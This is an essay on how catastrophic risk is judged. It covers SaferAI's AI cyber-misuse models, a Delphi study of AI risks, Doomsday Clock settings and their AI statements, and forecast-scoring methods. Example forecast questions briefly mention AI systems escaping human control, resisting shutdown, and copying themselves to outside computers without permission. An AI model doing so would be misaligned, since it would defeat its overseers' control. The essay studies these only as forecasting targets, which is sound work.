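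Organisers should therefore ask for ranges, let experts revise in private, and combine the whole distributions. The evidence for these steps is fairly good, and they take little extra effort. Performance weights probably help when there are enough seed questions and those questions resemble the target questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Clemen's view that a study probably needs more than ten seed questions, and adds that every extra question takes up the experts' time. A panel without good seed questions loses little by weighting its members equally.

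### Structured studies of AI risk

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, started with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which connected scores on one test of AI ability to one component of risk. It then built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes these models.

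Each model breaks the yearly damage into four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 7%, the total would be $21 million. Experts who disagree about the total can find out which factor they disagree about. They can't do that with the AI Safety Clock, because IMD set it at 18 minutes to midnight without publishing any scores.

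SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine models, in which a fairly skilled criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware. Following IDEA, each expert gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence for each factor. They then met online to discuss their answers, and each made a second set of estimates alone. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, ran the discussion.

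Experts had to estimate what each factor would be if AI could solve a particular task from a standard test of hacking ability, but nothing harder. With ten factors and five tasks for each, a full set meant 50 estimates with reasons. This took a lot of work, but the answers remain useful when a better model comes out, because the panel has already said what it expects if AI systems master a harder task.

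A written record is useful because it shows things that nobody would have noticed in a conversation that ended in consensus. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the starting value for attackers without AI, and may have overlooked that value. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. SaferAI also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some seemed to take disagreement into account and others hardly did.

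Organisers could catch some mistakes immediately by asking for the same estimate in two ways. In *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019) ask experts for the chance of a harmful attack when a company has no detected infections and when it has one. If the answers are 2% and 5%, their model implies a chance of about 12% for two infections. An expert who directly estimates 40% for two infections would then have to reconsider their answers.

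SaferAI used a language model to play five experts with different backgrounds, because human panels would have taken too long to make thousands of estimates. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times theirs. No one can yet tell which estimates were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists several other attempts to use language models this way, including one that found a moderate correlation with human ratings.

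A much larger Delphi study covered AI risk as a whole. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them online in three rounds between September and November 2025. About four in five completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and each expert rated only those in their own areas of expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons behind them, without names.

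For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. With practical, affordable safety measures, that figure fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

These figures may be less alarming than they sound, because "catastrophic" meant any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or equally grave damage to things like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused large enough losses. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some AI risks already seemed to cause more damage than that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels.

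The study doesn't give an overall probability either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks tended to happen together, the overall chance could be close to the largest figure for any one risk, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that the study didn't ask about them in combination. It is good for comparing risks, but much less informative about how close the world is to a catastrophe of any kind.

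They also acknowledge that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than most experts do. Each participant also judged the risks they worked on, which may seem especially serious to them. Anonymous rounds can't correct for these possible biases, because they only help panelists learn from one another.

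Cooke and his colleagues would hardly call this structured expert judgement. They discourage measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to many people, and prefer interviews or supervised meetings. SaferAI and the Delphi team both used written questions, private estimates and a clear rule for combining the answers, which the Doomsday Clock lacks. But neither tested its experts on seed questions, so there is no evidence yet that their panels are well calibrated.

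### What seed questions about today's AI can test

Organisers could easily find seed questions about AI, such as what the best model will score on a given test by June, how many ransomware attacks hospitals will report this year, or how much companies will spend on data centres. But the target questions are about events nobody has seen, such as an AI system escaping human control. An expert could know the hospital figures thoroughly and still have no insight into such an event.

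Colson and Cooke explain that researchers rarely get to observe the answers to target questions, which is why they needed experts in the first place. Their tests therefore show only that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions in the same study. Researchers have to assume that it also carries over to the targets. That assumption is fairly safe when the seeds are last year's food prices and the targets are next year's, but much less safe when the target is the first event of its kind.

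Breaking a risk into parts brings seed questions closer to the forecasts experts are asked to make. In SaferAI's ransomware model, researchers can count attacks and losses each year, at least roughly, and use those counts as seed questions for the same factors. If an expert is consistently wrong about current attack rates, there is little reason to trust their forecast for next year. This approach is harder to use for loss of control, where the most important factors, such as whether a system outside a laboratory would resist being shut down, have few or no past values.

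The answers to AI questions also share an obvious driver, the speed of progress. One unexpectedly strong model released in March could push the answers to 20 questions about test scores above an expert's 95% quantiles, and the expert would fail 20 times for a single mistake. Calleo shows that adding more questions doesn't solve this. If an expert's surprises on any two questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. At 0.5, the limit is about seven. It would be better to mix in questions with different causes, such as court rulings, electricity prices and hospital reports, even though some of these are further from the subject.

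Even language models need to answer a fair number of seed questions before their weights are useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several models' answers to a difficult multiple-choice test. With five seed questions per subject, separate weights for each subject got 85.9% of answers right, slightly less than a single set of weights for all subjects. With 50 per subject, they got 87.4% right and did better than the single set. Language models can answer as many seed questions as needed, but few human experts would answer 50 on each of several subjects.

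The form of the questions also matters. The classical model tests whether experts can put sensible ranges around quantities, but assessing a catastrophe means giving a small probability to a single event, which is a different skill. Someone whose 90% ranges are excellent may be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Testing that would take hundreds of questions about rare events. Even if an expert is right to give 1% to each of 100 independent events, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, which is also the likely result if the true risk of each is 0.1%.

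We can learn more from a bad result on seed questions than from a good one. Experts whose 90% ranges miss half the time on events in their own field have shown that they are overconfident, and there is little reason to think they are more careful about the end of civilisation. Experts who do well have shown that they know current AI and are honest about their own uncertainty. Their estimates of an unprecedented harm therefore deserve more attention, though a good result doesn't show that those estimates are right.

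## Does a setting mean the same thing from one year to the next?

Readers can't yet check an expert's estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe against the outcome, but they can compare it with the same expert's estimate a year later. The three positions differ first on how useful that comparison is. The keepers of the Doomsday Clock freely compare settings, whether they are one year apart or seventy. Their critics doubt that settings from different years are comparable. Supporters of structured elicitation would rather compare probabilities of a defined event.

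For two settings to be comparable, five things have to stay the same:

- the event that midnight stands for
- the period in which it might happen
- the scale, so that a second always stands for the same amount of danger
- the rule of judgement, so that the same facts would lead to the same setting
- the judges, unless somebody corrects for the difference between the old ones and the new

The Doomsday Clock's settings must keep the same meaning for only 12 months to support a warning that the world is worse off than last January, but for 65 years to support a claim that 2018 was as dangerous as 1953.

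### The event and the period

When Eugene Rabinowitch moved the hand to two minutes in 1953, he wrote that each major nation would soon be able to destroy "the urban civilization of any other nation". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) quoted him when the board chose the same setting. The headline of the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025) described the world as "closest ever to human extinction", but the text below it used the word "catastrophe" instead.

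A nuclear war that destroys one large country's cities is a very different event from human extinction. Somebody might reasonably put the chance of the first at 1% a year and the chance of the second at a hundredth of that.

The board has sometimes been more careful about what counts as an existential threat. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021), it wrote that the pandemic was not one because it would not obliterate civilisation, although it had killed more than two million people. But in the Bulletin's *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022), it described facial recognition that picks out people by ethnic group as a threat to human rights and "therefore, civilization as we know and practice it", which could be lost without anyone dying.

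The board doesn't say what period a setting covers, either. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes the Clock as a representation of how much time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe, but the 85 seconds aren't literal. Whether the danger has grown can depend on the period chosen. Suppose a new treaty cuts the risk of nuclear war from 0.2% to 0.15% a year, while new data raise the chance of a climate catastrophe within a hundred years from 5% to 15%, with none of that risk in the first ten years. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk over ten years falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the total over a hundred years rises from 22% to 27%. A board that looks ten years ahead should therefore move the hand away from midnight, while one that looks a hundred years ahead should move it closer.

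### Dangers added to the list

Climate change "isn't something that we were formally focused on prior to 2007", Rachel Bronson told The Walrus. According to Physics World, the board turned its attention to AI and other disruptive technologies more recently. Biology has also become more prominent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) gave gene editing and bioweapons a sentence in its discussion of emerging technologies, but by January 2022 biological threats had their own section.

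In 2007 the board moved the hand forward two minutes, citing climate change along with North Korea and Iran. The planet had already been warming for decades, so part of the move may reflect the board's decision to start counting an existing danger.

Suppose the yearly risk was 1% from nuclear war and 0.3% from climate change in both 2006 and 2007. A board that counted only nuclear war in 2006 and both dangers in 2007 would report a rise from 1% to 1.3%, even though neither risk had changed. It could avoid this confusion by publishing the 2007 setting with and without climate change.

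The board was probably right to widen its list of dangers, since a measure of man-made danger that ignored climate change would be less useful today. But adding dangers without removing any tends to move the Clock closer to midnight. Since 2007, the board has moved it forward nine times and back once, and nobody outside the board can say how much of that movement comes from the longer list.

### From minutes to seconds

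In January 2017 the board moved the hand by half a minute, the first time it had moved it by less than a minute. It explained that Donald Trump had been president for only days and had had little time to take official action. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it means the half minute reflects both how dangerous the board thought the new president was and how little it had seen of him. In 2020 the board gave the whole setting in seconds, for the first time according to GBH's *The Doomsday Clock moves to 90 seconds to midnight* (2023).

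Moves toward midnight have to shrink as the hand gets closer, because the board can't set the Clock to midnight unless the catastrophe has happened. From 85 seconds, two more 30-second moves would leave 25 seconds, and a third would go past midnight.

Each move could be read as a share of the time that was left. Going from ten minutes to five would then be as serious as going from two minutes to one, and the hand could keep moving forward without ever reaching midnight. The board seems to have reasoned similarly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), where it justified treating a single second as a grave warning "because the world is already perilously close to the precipice".

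| Year | Setting before | Setting after | Move | Share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 300 s | 180 s | 120 s | 40% |
| 2017 | 180 s | 150 s | 30 s | 17% |
| 2018 | 150 s | 120 s | 30 s | 20% |
| 2020 | 120 s | 100 s | 20 s | 17% |
| 2023 | 100 s | 90 s | 10 s | 10% |
| 2025 | 90 s | 89 s | 1 s | 1% |
| 2026 | 89 s | 85 s | 4 s | 4% |

The 2025 move is also the smallest in the Clock's history as a proportion of the time left to midnight. The board had room to move the hand further, since a move proportionally as large as the one in 2023 would have taken it to 81 seconds. The board may have meant that a setting of 89 seconds is itself extremely dangerous, whatever the size of the move. If so, readers learn very little from the difference between the one-second move in 2025 and the four-second move in 2026.

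### What counts as a reason to move

In January 2019 the board left the hand at two minutes to midnight, and wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019) that readers should not take the unchanged setting as a sign of stability. In January 2022 it found the world "no safer" than a year earlier and again left the hand where it was. In January 2025 it reported "no calamitous new developments" in nuclear weapons and a climate picture similar in many ways to the previous year's, but it moved the hand forward because worrying trends had continued and leaders had failed to change course.

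Those decisions seem to follow two different rules. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays at 1%, the chance of one within six years is almost 6%. The hand should then stay still if it shows the present year's danger, as it did in 2019 and 2022, but move forward every January if it shows how long the world has been running the risk. The one-second move in 2025 looks more like the latter, although the board also wrote that some of the old nuclear dangers had grown, and it may have moved the hand for that reason.

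The board has also changed how it treats promises. In 2010, promises were enough for it to move the hand back. In January 2021 it considered similar ones, as Joe Biden had offered to extend New START and was returning the United States to the Paris climate agreement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained that the bad events of 2020 "might justify" moving the hand forward, but that Biden's promises weighed against them. The board did not move the hand back because the promises had "not yet yielded substantive progress". If it had applied that standard in 2010, the hand would probably have stayed at five minutes to midnight.

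### A changing board

The board had 22 members in January 2023, according to Physics World's *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), and 18 in April 2024. Robert Rosner chaired it in 2019, and Daniel Holz was a co-chair by the time of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *At doom's doorstep* (2022). The number of Nobel laureates on the advisory Board of Sponsors has also changed, from 15 in 2019 to 11 in 2022, nine in 2025 and eight now.

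New members can move the hand even if nothing happens in the world. Suppose each of 20 members would choose 90 seconds, then five retire and their successors would each choose 70. The average falls by five seconds, more than the clock moved in 2026, though nobody has changed their mind. The board decides by consensus instead of averaging, so the real effect could be smaller or larger. Its members do disagree. In 2019, Bronson thanked the editor, John Mecklin, for blending "differences in viewpoints" into a single text and called this "no easy feat".

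Most board members stay from one year to the next and can remember what they meant by the previous setting, so the direction of a single January's move is the most trustworthy comparison the Clock offers. Longer comparisons depend on what was meant by members who have since left or died.

### Five settings of seven minutes

The Clock has stood at seven minutes in five separate periods, and the world was in a different state each time.

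| Year | Previous setting | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | – | Only the United States has atomic bombs |
| 1960 | 2 min | Both superpowers have hydrogen bombs but avoid direct confrontation |
| 1968 | 12 min | France and China have nuclear weapons; regional wars |
| 1980 | 9 min | Arms talks are deadlocked |
| 2002 | 9 min | Nuclear material is poorly guarded; the United States rejects treaties |

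There is little reason to expect that the risk was equal in all five years, though it could have been, since different dangers can add up to the same total. The 1947 setting was only a design choice. In 1960 Rabinowitch moved the clock from two minutes to seven by judging how much safer the world had become since the last setting, and in 2002 the board moved it from nine to seven by judging how much more dangerous the world had become.

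When people set a scale by adjusting the previous value, their errors accumulate. The Clock's 2002 move was the 14th after 1960. If each move was off by about a minute in a random direction, the total error would typically be √14 minutes, or nearly four. The 2002 setting of seven minutes to midnight could then easily correspond to three or eleven on the scale Rabinowitch used in 1960.

The board's habit of comparing the present with the Clock's whole history could limit this drift. But in 2002 its members would have needed to know how much risk Rabinowitch had meant by seven minutes, and he left reasons for his settings but no level of risk. The comparison of 2018 with 1953 has the same problem. Rabinowitch was worried that the two sides would soon be able to destroy cities, while the board of 2018 was worried about how leaders would use a power they had held for decades.

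### Ukraine as a test

In January 2022 the board called Ukraine "a potential flashpoint", noted the Russian troops on its border, and left the hand at 100 seconds to midnight. Russia invaded on 24 February. On 2 March, Bronson announced that the board would meet that week (Interfax, *Doomsday Clock keepers to meet this week to discuss Ukraine situation*).

The board published its decision five days later in *Bulletin Science and Security Board condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). It wrote that the invasion had brought a "nightmare scenario to life" and that Vladimir Putin was threatening to use nuclear weapons first if NATO stepped in. The board left the clock's hand where it was, because "this is what 100 seconds to midnight looks like". Many readers commenting on the statement wanted the hand to move. A self-described particle physicist called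 100 seconds "a fantasy", and another reader asked for the rationale.

When Bronson told The Walrus that the board had already counted the tension, she referred to "our decision in 2021". She presumably meant the late-2021 discussions that led to the January 2022 setting, because the board's January 2021 statement doesn't mention Ukraine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) then attributed the ten-second move "largely but not exclusively" to the invasion and the increased risk of nuclear escalation.

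The two decisions are consistent if the board had expected an invasion but not the war that followed. It would then have counted the expected danger in January 2022 and the rest a year later. By January 2023 the fighting was about to enter a second year, Russia had annexed Ukrainian territory, and both sides might go on believing they could win. The war had also damaged cooperation on climate change and arms control. In CNN's *The Doomsday Clock is ticking*, Jerry Brown, the Bulletin's executive chair, wrote of the "mounting dangers" of the invasion, which fits this reading.

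The board's two decisions are inconsistent if it treated the same facts as old news in March and as new in January. Some of the reasons overlap. In *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023), the Russian version of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2023 statement, the board called Russia's nuclear threats the worst nuclear development of 2022. It had already condemned such threats in March, when it left the clock unchanged, and it now added that warnings from others had stopped them for the moment. It also cited fighting around Ukrainian nuclear power plants, which a board member's commentary had covered in March.

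A more ordinary explanation is that the board may prefer to move the hand in January, and its first regular announcement after the invasion was in January 2023. That would be a reasonable policy for a Clock meant to show lasting changes, but it would mean that Bronson's explanation wasn't the real one.

A statement published in January 2022 could have told these explanations apart. It would have needed a few possible outcomes, the board's probability for each, and the setting it expected to choose. Here is an invented example:

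| Situation at the end of 2022 | Probability | Setting in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No full-scale invasion | 50% | 104 s |
| Invasion, but the fighting has stopped | 30% | 100 s |
| Invasion, and the fighting continues | 20% | 90 s |

If we can average seconds, the January 2022 setting should be 0.5 × 104 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 100 seconds, and the board would indeed have counted the tension. Once Russia invaded, the first row would no longer apply, and the probability-weighted average of the other two is 96 seconds. With this table, the board should have moved the hand four seconds in March and another six by the following January.

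The same calculation shows that a board can have "already factored in" an event completely only if the event is practically certain to happen, or if the board thinks it makes no difference to the danger. If the board had published a 95% chance of invasion, it could easily have defended leaving the hand alone in March. But the phrase it used, "a potential flashpoint", could describe a 10% chance as well as a 95% chance.

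The board did name one factor in advance that January, writing that its next setting would "be influenced by" the Nuclear Posture Review, a US government document on nuclear strategy. It hoped the review would reduce the role of nuclear weapons, but didn't say how far it would move the hand if the review did so or if it didn't. The government released the review in October 2022. The following January, the board didn't mention it in the press release or in the nuclear section of its statement, so readers can't tell whether the review influenced the setting.

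### AI in the statements from 2017 to 2026

The board's account of AI has changed a great deal in ten years. The table uses the board's yearly statements, except for 2023, when it uses the press release. The 2024 entry comes from the technology section of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024).

| Year | Move | What the board wrote about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | forward 30 s | Autonomous machines could become an existential threat in coming decades; autonomous weapons |
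| 2018 | forward 30 s | Weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision |
| 2019 | none | Rapid, "largely unmanaged" progress; autonomous weapons |
| 2020 | forward 20 s | "Frenzied" progress; military command and control; deepfakes |
| 2021 | none | No mention |
| 2022 | none | Surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang |
| 2023 | forward 10 s | No mention; disinformation, surveillance and space instead |
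| 2024 | none | Generative AI as the year's main technological development; existential risk "highly contested" |
| 2025 | forward 1 s | Military targeting; design of biological weapons; disinformation |
| 2026 | forward 4 s | Unreliable models; nuclear command; design of pathogens; disinformation; weaker regulation |

The most striking year is 2024, when the hand didn't move even though the board had just seen what it considered a dramatic advance in generative AI and discussed AI at much greater length than before. The board also welcomed new efforts to regulate the technology, including a European proposal and an executive order by President Biden. It may have thought the regulation offset the new models. Or it may have thought the models added little to the risk of catastrophe, since it argued that AI could do physical harm only through a link to devices in the physical world. It wrote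 that if somebody connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the existential threat would come from the nuclear weapons and not from AI.

Two years later the board listed the repeal of an executive order on AI safety among its concerns. Nothing the board published shows how much, if at all, the repeal helped to move the hand forward or the order had earlier held it back.

Nobody can work out AI's share of each move from the record. If each move is the sum of five contributions, from nuclear weapons, climate change, biology, AI and disinformation, then the contributions for 2026 add up to four seconds. AI could have contributed all four, or one second with nuclear weapons adding the other three, or six with improvements elsewhere taking two away. More years don't help, because each announcement adds one total and five unknowns, so the ten in the table give ten totals and 50 unknowns.

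The length of the AI passages can't replace the missing numbers. The board wrote far more about AI in 2024, when the clock's setting did not change, than in 2018, when it moved 30 seconds. The text can also leave things out, as Holz admitted about misaligned AI.

The contributions of different dangers may not even be additive. In 2018 the board wrote that the combination of nuclear, climate and technological dangers "would, in itself, justify" moving the hand. It then described a breakdown in the international order as a further reason and moved the hand 30 seconds. It may have chosen 30 seconds for the first set of dangers alone, in which case the breakdown added nothing.

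AI's share of the risk is even harder to measure because AI also affects the other dangers. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% from nuclear weapons without AI and 0.2% from AI without nuclear weapons. With both, it is 1.8%, because AI in command systems makes a mistaken launch more likely. If we count nuclear weapons first and then add AI, AI's share is 0.8 percentage points. If we count AI first, its share is 0.2 points and nuclear weapons account for the other 1.6. Both answers are correct, so the board would have to use the same method every year.

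## Can a risk judgement be scored before the catastrophe happens?

Even if 85 seconds meant the same thing every January, the setting could still be wrong. The usual way to check a judgement is to wait for the outcome, but nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe, and a bad enough one would leave nobody to do the checking. The Doomsday Clock's keepers and critics largely agree that outcomes can't test a setting, but supporters of structured elicitation think outsiders can identify a bad panel much earlier, provided it publishes probabilities.

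### What 79 quiet years rule out

The catastrophe that midnight represents hasn't happened in the 79 years since the Clock first appeared. If the chance of it had been 3.7% every year, the world would have had only about a 5% chance of getting this far, because 0.963 to the power of 79 is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the record therefore rules out only constant yearly risks above about 3.7%.

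| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 79 quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

A rate of 2% passes this test, although it would make a catastrophe within a century very likely.

The record is even less useful for AI, because the rate can't have been constant. No AI system in 1960 could have escaped human control. If we count only the four years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same calculation rules out only rates above 53% a year, and hardly anyone believes the rate is that high.

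### What survivors can't observe

Even this weak evidence may be too reassuring, because only survivors can count the years without a catastrophe. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows the effect with a toy model of a single disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption. If the eruption happens on 100 of 1,000 inhabited planets, and people survive it on only ten, 910 inhabited planets remain. Only ten of those, or 1.1%, have traces of an eruption. The true risk was 10%, so survivors who relied on their own planet's geological record would underestimate it about ninefold. If the eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have traces of one, however common eruptions were.

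How much this matters depends on what midnight means. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would leave billions to record it, so the 79 years without one count almost fully as evidence about its risk. They count for much less if midnight means human extinction. The Bulletin has used both definitions.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which concerns cosmic disasters that could destroy a planet or more. They argued that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, so the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, suggests that the disasters are rare. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that if disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given stretch of time doesn't depend on when it formed,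 so we couldn't infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. Even if Tegmark and Bostrom are right, their method requires a danger that has been steady for billions of years, so it can't be applied to AI.

### Scoring the questions that come due first

A panel can't yet score its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070, but it can score forecasts of events that should come earlier. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest arranging such questions as a tree, in which each answer changes the probabilities on later branches. The first question in their AI example is whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030. If it does, the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, and if it doesn't, 10%. Depending on the path through the tree, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe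 by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%.

Forecasters could fill a tree with questions that have nothing to do with the danger. To show this, the three built a second tree that begins by asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series. They propose a measure to tell good questions from bad ones:

evidence ratio = gap between the average estimates after "yes" and after "no" ÷ average spread of the forecasters' estimates after each answer

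Suppose forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average if the answer is yes and 2% if it is no, and their estimates have a standard deviation of five percentage points in the first case and three in the second. The evidence ratio is the difference between the two averages divided by the average standard deviation, or 8 ÷ 4 = 2. For the Red Sox question, it is close to zero. A high ratio means forecasters expect the answer to matter and roughly agree on how much, but they could still all be wrong about the link between a programming test and a catastrophe.

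The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to test whether accuracy on early questions can help us judge forecasts on later ones. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have answers. Participants' accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-run risks.

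That result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to settle the argument about AI by asking the best forecasters. The accurate participants disagreed over the long-run risk about as much as everyone else did, so their accuracy gives us little reason to favour either low or high estimates. But there were only 38 questions, some on topics like the price of hydrogen, and they all came due within about three years. The next large group resolves in 2030 and will be a better test, though 2030 is still a long way short of 2070.

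### Answers that contradict each other

Risk estimates can be checked for contradictions before any catastrophe happens. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe in general. A disaster can't be less likely to happen by 2050 than by 2030. And the overall chance of disaster can't be lower than the chance from the most dangerous cause, or higher than the sum of the chances from each cause.

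A set of answers can obey these rules and still imply something the expert doesn't believe. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2035 and 6% by the end of 2050. Counting from the end of 2026, this implies a hazard rate of about 0.57% a year up to 2035 and 0.07% a year afterwards, an eightfold drop. The expert may think that either catastrophe will come soon or people will learn to control the technology, or may have chosen 6% simply because it is a bit more than 5%. The organiser can find out by showing the expert both rates.

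Organisers have to run these checks on each person's answers as well as on the panel's medians, because the medians can look inconsistent even when every expert's answers are consistent. If three experts each see a 10% risk from only one cause, and each names a different cause, the median for every cause is zero but the median for the total is 10%.

A stricter check is to ask for the same probability in two forms, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with members of the public. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that people who gave the chance of human extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put it about a million times lower than people who gave a percentage. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. One of the institute's staff replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected because they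 had thought about the numbers before. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change estimates by a factor of about 1,000, so an AI panel ought to ask in both forms.

Checking for coherence can't show which of two consistent people is right. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. Both pairs are coherent, because each rates extinction as no more likely than catastrophe, but the extinction estimates differ by a factor of six.

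### Conditional questions

Conditional questions commit a panel in advance to how it will revise its estimate. Suppose the panel gives a 30% chance that, by 2028, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers without permission. It puts the chance of a later catastrophe at 12% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't. Its overall estimate must then be 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%. If a system does copy itself this way, readers will expect the panel to raise its estimate to about 12%. A panel that goes only to 6% will have to explain what else has changed. The invented table of settings for Ukraine would have committed the Bulletin in the same way. This check shows whether the panel does what it said it would do, but not whether 12% was a good estimate.

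Judging a policy by a pair of conditional questions can go badly wrong. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Covid deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying. An AI panel would run into the same problem if it asked about licences for advanced models. Experts might estimate a higher risk with licences than without, because they expect Congress to require them only after a frightening accident.

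The remedy is to ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same, and to compare this with a forecast for the world as it is. The difference between the two is an estimate of the policy's effect. Nobody can score that estimate, because Congress won't enact the policy immediately.

### Predicting another group's answer

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions like this one, which have no answer or won't have one for decades. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. Closer predictions win bigger prizes. If a forecaster believes the other group is skilled and trying hard, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate of the truth. Organisers can score the predictions within days, even for a question about 2100.

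Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Each person made ten forecasts for the end of that month, on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group could win a prize for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, measured by a Brier score. The second could win it for forecasts close to those of 17 superforecasters. The third got no reward for accuracy.

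The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| What the prize rewarded | People | Error of best guesses | Error of whole ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (winners drawn at random) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

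Forecasters rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' answers made best guesses as accurate as those of forecasters rewarded for predicting real outcomes, though their ranges were slightly less accurate. Both groups did clearly better than forecasters with no incentive. In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams largely agreed on how the policies ranked.

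The experiment is less reassuring about the long run than it looks. Every question resolved in under four weeks, and the 17 superforecasters were competing to be close to the outcomes. The people predicting their forecasts therefore had a target that was tied to the facts. When two groups predict each other's estimates for 2100, neither group has a target tied to real outcomes.

Both groups can also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Whichever number they settle on, nobody gains by changing alone. They will settle on the serious answer only if everyone knows that one of them will do the work regardless. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers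 beforehand, so organisers have to keep secret who is in each group.

For AI, the worst problem is probably private information. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't gets a better score by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each member of a team of 50 independently has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is about 0.5%. For a panel of 20 split into two teams of ten, that chance would be 35%. Some of the most important facts about AI are also confidential results inside companies, which a team can't find by searching. An employee who had seen those results would have a reason to answer as if they didn't exist.

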